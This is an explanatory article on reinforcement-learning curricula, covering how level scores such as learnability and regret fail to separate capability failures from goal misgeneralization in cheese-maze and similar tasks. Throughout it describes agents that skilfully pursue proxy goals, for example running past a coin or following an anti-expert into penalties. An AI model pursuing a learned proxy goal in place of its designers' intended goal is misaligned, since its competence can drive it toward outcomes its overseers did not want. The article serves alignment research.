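# Telling capability failures from goal misgeneralization in level scores

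## Levels, level scores and the different reasons for a low reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Agents often practise on many versions of one task, such as thousands of different mazes, and several training methods use an automatic teacher to choose the next version. The teacher bases its choice on a number it computes from the agent's performance. When the agent gets little reward, that number usually reflects the low reward but not its cause. The maze may have no solution, the agent may lack the skill to solve it, or the agent may have skilfully gone somewhere its designers did not want it to go. A lack of skill is a capability failure. Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralization, and it needs a different remedy.

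### Policies, levels and returns

The simulated maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main terms. A mouse starts on a 13-by-13 grid, moves one square at a time and can collect a piece of cheese. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends when the mouse collects the cheese or after 128 steps. A *level* is one particular arrangement of walls, starting square and cheese. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, which gives the probability of stepping up, down, left or right in every situation. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely.

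The mouse receives a reward of 1 for collecting the cheese and 0 for every other step. This reward is *sparse* because most of the agent's actions bring no feedback. The *return* is the total reward in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, cheese collected on step d gives a return of γ^(d−1). If γ is 0.9, a mouse that needs five steps gets about 0.66 and a mouse that needs twenty gets about 0.14. A mouse that never collects the cheese gets 0, whether it stands still, circles in a dead end or walks quickly to the wrong place.

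### Why a teacher needs a score

A developer can usually say which features of an environment may vary, but finds it much harder to say which variations are worth practising on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer can describe the possible positions of the objects without knowing which arrangements are typical. Dennis and colleagues proposed automating the choice of variations and named the problem unsupervised environment design (UED). Training starts from a random policy. A teacher generates levels that suit this policy, the agent trains on them, and the teacher generates new levels for the improved policy.

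Domain randomization picks levels at random, regardless of what the agent can already do, and tends to miss rare but important cases. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk around to the exit. The door blocks the only route in just a small subset, and those are the levels from which the agent would learn to use a key.

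The teacher needs a *level score*, a number computed from the agent's behaviour on a level and used to decide whether to train on it. Some teachers learn to generate high-scoring levels. Others draw levels at random and replay the ones that score high. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) writes the score as a function of both the policy and the level, so the same maze can score high in the first week of training and low in the second. Domain randomization is the special case in which every level has the same score. Scores in use include regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return, and learnability, p(1−p), where the success rate p is the fraction of attempts that earn the reward.

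Low reward is a poor level score by itself because it can mark either a level where the agent has much to learn or one that is impossible. Dennis and colleagues found that a teacher that minimized the agent's reward in their navigation task produced mazes whose goal nobody could reach, and they took this as a reason to prefer regret. This is also the earliest and clearest case of a teacher producing bad levels because its score did not distinguish between the causes of low reward.

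### True goals, proxy goals and distinguishing levels

Suppose the cheese sits in the top-left corner on nearly every training level. The reward is based on the *true goal*, "go to the cheese". But a mouse that learned the *proxy goal*, "go to the top-left corner", would make the same moves almost every time and collect nearly as much reward in training. Finding out which goal the mouse learned requires a *distinguishing level*, which is a level on which an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally and still do badly on the true goal.

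Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact by comparing sets of policies. For a given level, let T be the set of policies that earn the highest possible return under the true goal, and let Q be the set of policies that earn the highest possible return under the proxy goal. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

Q ⊆ T,

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For the opposite case they allow a tolerance δ ≥ 0. Let T(δ) be the set of policies whose true return falls short of the best by at most δ. The level is distinguishing if Q is not contained in T(δ), so that at least one optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal costs more than δ by the true goal. With δ = 0 every level belongs to exactly one class. With a larger δ there may be levels in between, where pursuit of the proxy goal costs something but not much.

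In a level with the cheese five steps from the mouse and well away from the corner, the best true return is about 0.66 if γ is again 0.9. A policy that takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but has a true return of zero, so the level is distinguishing for any δ below 0.66. Another policy might touch the corner first and then go back for the cheese. It does equally well on the proxy goal, which rewards only the first visit to the corner, and loses less true return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because the definition requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal, and a particular agent may have learned a different one.

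The definition deliberately covers only whether pursuing the proxy goal hurts the true goal, not the reverse, because its purpose is to identify levels where training discourages the wrong goal. Training on a non-distinguishing level never discourages the proxy goal, however often the agent plays it, as long as the agent pursues that goal optimally. The definition also depends only on the level and the pair of goals, not on the agent. A mouse that navigates poorly can get lost on a distinguishing level too, so knowing that a level is distinguishing isn't enough to explain why an agent failed there.

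### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They distinguish two reasons an agent that did well in training might earn low reward in a different environment. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They trained one agent on the video game CoinRun, where it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They trained another agent in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that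 corner after they moved the cheese.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around many obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. It scored much lower than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random. A plain-language summary, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes goal misgeneralization,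 which occurred here even though the designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward.

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they judge by whether a little extra tuning would bring out the behaviour. If a mouse walks confidently to the corner while the cheese lies behind a kind of door it has never learned to open, this is goal misgeneralization under the first definition but a capability failure under the second, because a mouse with the right goal would also have failed to reach the cheese. The second definition suits a teacher better because applying it means considering what would have to change before the agent could succeed,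 but it also requires evidence that a single failed episode cannot provide.

The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization predates the term "goal misgeneralization". Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures, where a system performs poorly in a novel situation, from "malign" ones, where it performs capably toward an unintended objective. Langosco and colleagues credit the first explicit split between capabilities and goals to two 2019 works, one by Evan Hubinger and co-authors on learned optimization and Mikulik's *2-D Robustness*. That same year, Hubinger also suggested a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the real goal. Langosco and colleagues built their cheese maze from that suggestion, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the maze with the cheese at the top left.

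Langosco and colleagues altered their environments to provoke the failure, whereas Shah and colleagues did not design the sphere-visiting agent to show it. A few examples of either kind don't show how often an agent acts purposefully in an unfamiliar level. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more broadly. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and, separately, how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They then fitted a single preference score to each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices in pairs left out of the fitting. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of cases.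 Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. At least in mazes like these, one cannot assume that an agent that misses its reward on an unfamiliar level was acting aimlessly.

### Four levels and three zeros

Suppose a mouse has trained almost entirely on levels with cheese in the top-left corner and has learned to head for that corner. It then plays four levels.

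| Level | Layout | What the mouse does | Reward | Reason | Distinguishing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walls enclose the cheese in the interior; the corner is open | Walks to the corner | 0 | Unsolvable level | No |
| B | Cheese in the corner, behind a difficult maze | Gets lost | 0 | Capability failure | No |
| C | Cheese in the open, away from the corner | Ignores the cheese on its way to the corner | 0 | Goal misgeneralization | Yes |
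| D | Cheese in the corner, easy to reach | Collects the cheese every time | 1 | None: the mouse succeeds | No |

The agent earns zero reward on levels A, B and C. Level A is the *unsolvable level*, on which no policy can earn reward. Such levels can occur without a malicious teacher, because the generator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use puts a wall on each free square with a probability of 25 per cent and does not check that a path to the cheese exists. Level A is non-distinguishing because every policy earns zero by the true goal and is therefore optimal, including the policies that go to the corner.

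Watching the mouse helps identify level B, where it visibly wanders, but hardly helps tell A from C, since in both it goes straight to the corner and earns nothing. The difference is that the walls on level A would keep even a mouse with the right goal from earning a reward. Langosco and colleagues' wording therefore excludes level A, because it requires that the reward be low *because of* the different goal. Their formal definition requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour, both of which occur on level A. This discrepancy did not affect their CoinRun experiment, since they always put the coin where the agent could get to it, but when a teacher generates its own levels, the reward is not guaranteed to be reachable.

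In a small maze, a program can check whether a level is solvable by searching for a path. In complex environments, as Mead and colleagues point out, this check is often intractable. Their method therefore treats any level that the agent has never solved as unsolvable and sets its score to zero. This sensibly guards against impossible levels, but if the mouse has failed every attempt so far, the rule discards B and C along with A.

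A mouse's behavior can be misleading even when we know where the walls are. Suppose the mouse can reach the cheese, but walls seal off the corner. No policy can then achieve the proxy goal, so all policies are equally optimal for it, including those that avoid the cheese, and the level counts as distinguishing. A mouse trying to reach the corner might well pace along a wall and look as lost as the mouse on level B.

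The success on level D is ambiguous too. A mouse seeking the cheese would take the same route as one seeking the corner, so a perfect record on levels like it is no evidence that the agent has learned the true goal.

### Why the cause matters

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that an improvement that fixes one kind of failure can make the other worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow from an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and the reward model to choose among them. If the transition model is poor, the mouse misjudges where the corridors go and gets lost, as on level B, and a better transition model fixes this. But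 if the reward model puts a high value on the top-left corner wherever the cheese is, a better transition model takes the mouse to the corner more reliably, and the mouse no longer finds the cheese by getting lost.

This argument proposes a mechanism without experimental evidence, and it assumes that the reward model is systematically wrong. The maze agents described above do not plan with explicit models of this kind, and Ngo and colleagues present the planning agent mainly as a source of intuition for the wider case. But the intuition carries over fairly well, because it requires only that skill and goal can improve separately. The CoinRun agent kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, which suggests that they can.

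A capable agent with a wrong goal can also be more dangerous than an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a capable agent pursuing a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. The agent that followed the anti-expert was a mild example, since it did worse than random movement. In the cheese maze, the reward never falls below zero and so cannot reflect this kind of harm. A score based on reward alone therefore cannot rank level C as more worrying than level B.

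The reason for a low score affects which levels the teacher should offer next. Practice on level A is wasted. Practice on levels like B makes the mouse a better navigator, but these levels are non-distinguishing and give it no reason to stop preferring the corner. Only levels like C, where the cheese is reachable and outside the corner, reward the mouse for going to the cheese instead of the corner. A teacher that responded to every zero with more levels like B would end up with the mouse in Ngo and colleagues' argument, which can find its way through any maze but still goes to the wrong place.

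## Why success rates and learnability merge the failures

Several training methods score levels by learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds equally often on two levels, both get the same score, even if it lacked skill on one and pursued the wrong goal on the other. Any other formula that uses only p has the same limitation.

### What the success rate leaves out

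In the cheese maze, an attempt either earns the reward or does not. Any score computed from the success rate p alone is the same for two levels with the same p, whatever the mouse did there. Level A is unsolvable, level B is difficult, and in level C the mouse pursues the wrong goal, but all three have p = 0 and so receive the same score.

Keeping the full list of outcomes does not help a teacher tell why the agent failed. While the policy stays fixed, the attempts are independent, and a particular sequence of n attempts with k successes has probability p^k(1−p)^(n−k). This probability depends on the level only through p, so more attempts only improve the estimate of p. The teacher needs other evidence, such as the mouse's path, its behaviour on related levels or the layout of the walls.

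Richer rewards restore some of the missing information. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a target. The robot earns 4 points for arriving and a little for each movement towards the target. It loses 4 points for a collision and 0.01 for every time step. A robot that crashes and a robot that drives smoothly to the wrong place receive different sequences of rewards, so a teacher that recorded each kind of reward separately could often tell the two failures apart.

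Adding the rewards together removes much of this difference. One collision carries the same penalty as 400 time steps. Ignoring discounting, the small rewards for approaching the target sum to a fixed multiple of the total distance gained. A robot that ends up three metres from the target therefore gets the same sum of these rewards whether it got stuck there or went there on purpose. None of the rewards measures progress towards a wrong goal, because the designers would have to know the wrong goal to include such a reward.

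Frequent rewards can even cause the confusion. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, a teacher in which a language model writes new levels for the survival game Craftax and gives each level a goal. Craftax also rewards players for simple actions such as eating and gathering resources. Without an extra incentive, the agent collected these rewards and ignored the level's goal. The language model then could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game.

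The bonus works because the Craftax agent was following rewards that were actually available. On level C, the cheese is already the only source of reward. Raising that reward from 1 to 10 would change nothing for a mouse that never reaches the cheese.

### Where p(1−p) comes from

A teacher that simply prefers easy levels, or hard ones, does badly. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compares both preferences with p(1−p) on two tasks that reward only success. In one, the agent steers a point through a gate, and in the other, BasicKarel, it transforms one grid pattern into another. The table shows mean reward after a million training steps.

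| How the teacher chose tasks | Point through a gate | BasicKarel |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer low p | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prefer high p | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Choose at random | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Prefer high p(1−p) | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The teacher's trial runs to estimate p raised the total on the gate task from 1 million steps to about 17 million. Another version replaced p with the critic's prediction, needed no extra steps and reached 0.71 on both tasks.

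The preference for intermediate difficulty predates the formula p(1−p), where p is the success rate. Tzannetos and colleagues took it from the "zone of proximal development" in educational psychology, the range of tasks just beyond what a learner can reliably do. In reinforcement learning, Florensa and co-authors had earlier sampled tasks at random from those whose success rate fell between two thresholds, which had to be tuned. The formula replaces the thresholds with a smooth curve that reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues adopted it under the name learnability and justified it in three ways.

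The most intuitive justification for the learnability score, p(1−p), is that it estimates the agent's expected improvement. The success rate p measures the chance that the agent has a rewarding experience to learn from, and 1−p measures how much it could still improve. This is a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the agent could eventually succeed every time.

Rutherford and colleagues also cite a result that Tzannetos and colleagues proved for a very simple setting. Each task consists of one choice between two actions. The good action reaches the goal with probability p\*, and the other never does. If the agent picks the good action with probability q, its success rate is p = q·p\*. It learns with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. A failed attempt brings no reward and changes nothing. A successful one raises the agent's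 preference for the good action by η(1−q), where η is the learning rate, and lowers its preference for the other action by the same amount. Successes happen with probability p, so the expected progress towards the ideal policy is

p · 2η(1−q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p\*).

When p\* = 1, this is proportional to p(1−p). The factor p appears because the agent learns only from successes, and the factor 1−p because an agent that nearly always picks the good action has little left to change.

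The proof assumes that practice on one task has no effect on any other. But goal misgeneralization arises from effects between tasks. For example, practising on levels with cheese in the corner changes what the mouse does when the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem therefore doesn't show which levels would correct a wrong goal.

The p(1−p) score can also be misleading when perfect success is impossible. Tzannetos and colleagues' full rule is p(p\*−p), where p\* is the best success rate any policy could achieve. They seldom know p\*, so they set it to 1, and they warn that this can lead to poor task choices when the true values are below 0.5. Suppose luck limits even the best policy to 40 per cent on some level. As the agent approaches that limit, the full rule falls to zero, but p(1−p) rises to 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, although the agent has nothing left to learn.

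Knowing p\*, the best possible success rate, would not fix the score on levels A to C. This rate is 0 on level A and 1 on levels B and C, which distinguishes A from the other two, but the full rule multiplies it by p = 0, so the product is 0 on all three levels.

The remaining justification is statistical. Let X be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Since X² = X, the variance of X is

E[X²] − E[X]² = p − p² = p(1−p).

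Learnability therefore measures how inconsistent the agent's results are. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) connected this variance to learning in a much broader class of algorithms. They considered tasks with a reward only at the end and methods that adjust a policy along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. For a small adjustment, the improvement is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Under some assumptions about correlations, that squared length is at most p(1−p) times a factor that depends on how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. A large improvement is therefore possible but not guaranteed when learnability is high, and impossible when it is zero.

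This is a good defence of the zero on level C. If the mouse never reaches the cheese there, practising on level C teaches it almost nothing at that point. The defence assumes that the agent predicts future reward roughly correctly. If its critic wrongly predicted cheese in the corner, the missing reward would count as worse than expected, and training could still steer the mouse away from the corner for a while. This effect would fade as the critic learned to predict no reward there.

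### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues turned the score into a training method called Sampling For Learnability (SFL). With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy on each level for 2,000 steps without training it, and record the success rate p.
3. Compute p(1−p) for each level and keep the 1,000 highest-scoring levels in a buffer.
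4. Update the policy 50 times. Each update uses 256 levels, half drawn at random from the buffer and half newly generated.
5. Build a new buffer using the improved policy, and repeat.

The best settings varied by environment. For JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues kept only 100 levels in the buffer and trained only on those. For Minigrid, a simple maze environment, they generated 25,000 levels each time. In the cheese maze, where an attempt lasts at most 128 steps, the default 2,000 steps would allow at least 15 attempts per level.

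They compared SFL with domain randomization and with PLR and ACCEL, two methods that choose levels by estimates of regret. Their main test used 10,000 random solvable levels. For each trained agent, they found the small percentage of levels where it did worst, then ran it on those levels again to get a fair estimate of its success rate. In single-agent JaxNav, the methods performed similarly on average, but SFL did clearly better on the worst levels. It also beat the other methods on the worst levels in Minigrid and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. SFL outperformed them in a four-robot version of JaxNav as well.

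The extra trial runs require no gradient calculations, and thousands of them can run in parallel, which limits the time they add. Training with them took about 46 minutes in single-agent JaxNav, compared with 42 for domain randomization. The difference was larger with four robots, at roughly 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL.

These are strong results for robustness of skill, but they do not extend to goals. Rutherford and colleagues did not build a proxy goal into any of the environments, so an agent that did badly on a level presumably lacked the skill to do better.

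In their measurements, averaged over training, the random levels that SFL sampled had a mean success rate of 0.69, a median of 0.99 and a mean learnability of 0.01. Mean learnability can be this low only if the agent solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never, so the mean success rate implies that it almost never solved about three levels in ten. Some of these had no solution and others were too hard for the agent, but both kinds had a learnability close to zero. The levels that SFL selected had a mean success rate of 0.59 and a mean learnability of 0.22, while the buffers of PLR and ACCEL mostly held levels that the agent had already mastered.

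Rutherford and colleagues also tried other curves. Moving the peak from p = 0.5 to 0.6 worked best in JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 worked poorly. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 worked worse than p(1−p) but better than the regret-based methods. Every curve they tried was zero at p = 0, so levels A, B and C would get the same score under any of them.

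### Other rewards and current uses

SFL requires outcomes that are either success or failure. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, extended it to other rewards by starting from the variance interpretation. If returns can take many values, their spread over repeated attempts can stand in for p(1−p). Monette and colleagues found that spread alone was misleading, because in several environments returns also varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels in the buffer:

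score = σ(level) × N(μ(level); μ, σ²).

Here σ(level) and μ(level) are the standard deviation and mean of the agent's returns on that level, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those level means across the buffer. A level whose mean return is two standard deviations below the buffer average gets about 14 per cent of the weight of an average level.

The correction makes sense if very low returns mean that a level is too hard. But the bell curve also lowers a level's score when the agent loses most of its return there by pursuing a wrong goal. In the cheese maze, a mouse that always misses the cheese has a return of zero with no spread, so the new score is also zero.

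With the new score, Monette and colleagues outperformed the best earlier UED method on Craftax. In XLand-Minigrid, their training method improved considerably on earlier ones only when they combined it with learnability. In Minigrid, where they could calculate regret exactly, using it gave much better results on the worst levels than any alternative.

Learnability is still used. DiCode picks existing levels with high learnability as starting points for new ones. When its developers picked them at random instead, the mean return fell from 48.55 to 46.44, and the success rate against one advanced enemy fell from 14.7 to 0.6 per cent. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system that generates research tasks for algorithm-discovery programs, uses SFL as the starting code for its tasks on environment design.

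Developers of language models filter training tasks similarly. Foster and colleagues estimated the learnability of mathematics questions from eight attempts each and matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that drops tasks the model reliably solves or never solves. *LEGO-RL* (2026) kept only coding tasks that its model solved one to three times in four attempts. The model never solved 72.7 per cent of the tasks in the pool and always solved 13.4 per cent. The paper also reports faulty grading code in about 2.5 per cent of the tasks inspected, and a task with a broken grader can have the same pass rate of zero as a hard one.

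### Six levels and two scores

The table applies learnability to levels A to D and adds two levels that the same mouse solves 30 per cent of the time.

| Level | What the mouse does | Reason for its failures | p | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walks to the corner; walls enclose the cheese | Unsolvable level | 0 | 0 |
| B | Gets lost; the cheese is in the corner | Capability failure | 0 | 0 |
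| C | Ignores the cheese and walks to the corner | Goal misgeneralization | 0 | 0 |
| D | Collects the cheese in the corner every time | None | 1 | 0 |
| E | Walks to the corner and crosses the cheese by accident in 30% of attempts | Goal misgeneralization | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| F | Tries to reach the cheese in the corner but gets lost in 70% of attempts | Capability failure | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The success rate at least separates level D from levels A, B and C, whereas learnability gives all four a score of zero. This suits a teacher designed to avoid both mastered and hopeless levels, but a score of zero carries less information than the success rate used to compute it.

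Accidents like those on level E can happen in ordinary layouts. Suppose the corner is three columns to the left of the mouse and two rows up, with no walls in between, and the cheese is two squares to the left of the mouse. Three of the ten shortest routes to the corner pass over the cheese. A mouse that picks among these ten routes at random and ignores the cheese will collect it 30 per cent of the time, much as the CoinRun agent could pick up a coin that happened to be in its way.

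Practice on level E may help, since each accidental reward makes the routes through the cheese more likely. The mouse might learn to look for cheese, or it might learn only to go left first when the walls are arranged as they are in level E. Either would raise p on level E, so an increase in p does not show which one it learned. On level F, the same increase could come from better navigation alone.

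The DiCode paper acknowledges a related problem with luck. If chance keeps a level's success rate near 0.5, learnability stays near its maximum and the teacher keeps choosing that level. The paper suggests also measuring learning progress, the rate at which the success rate changes. This would lower the score of a level that depends on luck, but it would not separate A, B and C, where p stays at zero, or E and F if practice raised p equally fast on both.

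### Too few attempts

The teacher has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. If the agent's true success rate on a level is 0.05, the chance of no success in ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In that case the teacher would compute a learnability of zero, although the true value is 0.0475. With four attempts, as in the screening of the coding tasks, the chance of seeing no success rises to 81 per cent. The teacher would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

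Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a level is impossible. An agent that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty tries. The levels misjudged this way are the ones where telling the failures apart matters most. A mouse that goes to the cheese on one attempt in twenty has shown that the cheese is reachable and that it can get there, which rules out level A and makes a lack of skill less likely. A teacher that saw only ten of the failed attempts would classify the level as impossible.

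Small samples also make the estimate too low on average. If p̂ is the observed success rate in K attempts, the expected value of p̂(1−p̂) is (K−1)/K times the true learnability. Foster and colleagues mention the standard remedy of multiplying the estimate by K/(K−1), which corrects the average but leaves estimates of zero unchanged.

### When the wrong goal becomes a habit

The score may fall as the mouse pursues the corner more consistently, because the mouse will reach the cheese less often. Learnability would then give the least practice to the levels where the wrong goal is most firmly established. A simple model, meant as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows when this happens.

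Suppose that on each attempt at a distinguishing level the mouse heads for the corner with probability w and for the cheese otherwise. When it heads for the cheese, it gets there with probability s, its skill. When it heads for the corner, it crosses the cheese by accident with probability a. Its success rate is

p = (1−w)s + wa.

For a skilled mouse (s = 1) on a level where the route to the corner never crosses the cheese (a = 0), p = 1−w and the score is w(1−w). If the mouse always goes to the cheese, it scores 0 because it has mastered the level. As it chooses the corner more often, the score rises to 0.25 at w = 0.5, then falls to 0.09 at w = 0.9 and about 0.01 at w = 0.99. The expectation therefore holds for this mouse only once it chooses the corner more often than the cheese. For a less skilled mouse with s = 0.4, the score falls from the outset, from 0.24 at w = 0 to 0.16 at w = 0.5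 and 0.04 at w = 0.9.

When the agent can earn the reward by accident, p approaches a as w approaches 1, so the score approaches a(1−a). On level E, the score would settle at 0.21. If half of the routes crossed the cheese, it would settle at the maximum of 0.25. A firmly established wrong goal drives the score to zero only where the agent's route never earns the reward by chance.

Under the same model, learnability might *prevent* goal misgeneralization. Early in training, the mouse's moves are still fairly random, and it sometimes finds the cheese on levels like C. If it does so on one attempt in five, the score is 0.16. At first, many levels with cheese in the corner have similar scores, because the mouse solves those only some of the time too. But if it masters them while it still reaches the cheese only sometimes on levels like C, their scores drop towards zero, and levels like C become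 some of the highest-scoring levels left. SFL would then fill its buffer with levels like C and reward the mouse for going to the cheese before it formed a habit of going to the corner.

Whether this happens depends on the order in which the mouse masters the ordinary levels and forms the habit of going to the corner. These may be the same process, since going to the corner succeeds on those levels. Some training algorithms include a bonus for random behaviour, which would delay the mouse from settling into one behaviour. Rutherford and colleagues set this bonus to zero in JaxNav and Minigrid.

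The sample must also contain distinguishing levels. In their experiments on goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of such levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. If the share is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 levels contains five distinguishing levels on average. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the sample contains any is only 39 per cent. SFL also replaces its whole buffer every 50 updates, so it can use a rare level for at most 50 updates after finding it. In a run of 2,250 updates, the length used for single-agent JaxNav, SFL would sample new levels 45 times. At a share of 1 in 10,000, it would find about 22 distinguishing levels in total.

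Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied maximizing learnability in the context of goal misgeneralization. They thought it might help to the extent that it increases training on distinguishing levels. No later test appears to have been published, so the hopeful scenario and the worry about settled habits are both still inferences from the formula.

Their cheese maze would suit a direct test. Researchers could train mice with SFL at each share of distinguishing levels and track the proportion of distinguishing levels in the buffer and the success rate on them during training. If the hopeful scenario is right, the proportion should rise as the mouse masters the ordinary levels, and success on the distinguishing levels should then rise too. If the habit forms too early, the proportion should fall while the mouse still walks to the corner, except on levels where it happens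 to cross the cheese.

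## How regret estimates treat each failure

Learnability is zero on all three levels: A, which is unsolvable; B, where the mouse gets lost; and C, where it walks past the cheese to the corner. Regret compares the agent's return with the best possible return on the level, so it separates A from B and C but gives B and C the same score. A teacher seldom knows the best possible return, and the usual ways of estimating it lose part of regret's ability to separate A from the other two. They lose most of it when the agent has learned to expect reward in the wrong place.

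### Exact regret

For a policy π and a level θ, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret as

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all policies. Without discounting, the best return in the cheese maze is 1 if a path to the cheese exists and 0 if none does. The mouse's expected return is its success rate p.

| Level | Reason for the failures | Best return | p | Regret | p(1−p) |
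|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsolvable level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Capability failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Goal misgeneralization | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Goal misgeneralization | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| F | Capability failure | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Regret is 1−p on every solvable level and 0 on every unsolvable one, so the only information it adds to the success rate is whether the level has a solution. B and C are both solvable, as are E and F, so regret does not distinguish a mouse that gets lost from one that pursues the wrong goal.

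Regret is highest on the levels where the wrong goal is most firmly established, whereas learnability falls toward zero there. For a skilled mouse that heads for the corner with probability w and never meets the cheese on the way, learnability is w(1−w) and regret is w.

Discounting makes regret depend on the distance to the cheese. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that never collects cheese five steps away has a regret of 0.66, and one that never collects cheese twenty steps away has a regret of 0.14. Dennis and colleagues welcomed this effect because it makes regret highest on the easiest levels that the agent still fails. An easy level C would then have higher regret than a long maze like B, but only because its cheese is closer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which makes the two regrets nearly equal, at 0.996 and 0.981.

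Regret can also be high because the agent can't see enough to choose well, even if it has the skill and the right goal. Suppose the cheese lies at the end of one of two identical corridors, and the mouse has time to try only one. On each level, the best policy goes straight to the corridor with the cheese and earns 1. A mouse that can't see the cheese succeeds half the time at best, so its average regret is at least 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret. It doesn't arise in their mazes, where the mouse sees the whole grid, but it can arise in Minigrid and JaxNav, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

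### Solving the level

In a small maze, a program can compute the best return directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of squares. It starts with a distance of 1 between neighbouring open squares and infinity between all others. It then goes through the squares one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that square is shorter than the best found so far. If the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese has length d, the best return is γ^(d−1). When the cheese is unreachable, as in level A, d = ∞ and the formula gives a best return of zero without a special rule.

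Their *oracle-latest* estimator subtracts the current policy's average return from this figure:

oracle-latest = best possible return − average return of the current policy.

Only the second term is an estimate. The score is 0 on level A, and it stays at γ^(d−1) on levels B and C for as long as the mouse keeps failing.

The computation that solvers like this need grows quickly with the number of objects in a level. In another of their environments, Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Levels have three keys and ten chests or the reverse, so it can open at most three chests. The solver considers every order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests, or 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences per level. By the same formula, ten keys and ten chests would give about 2 × 10¹⁷. A robot moving through continuous space has infinitely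 many possible routes, so a solver can't list them all. Rutherford and colleagues call exact regret intractable in all but the simplest tasks, which is why most teachers rely on estimates.

### A second agent

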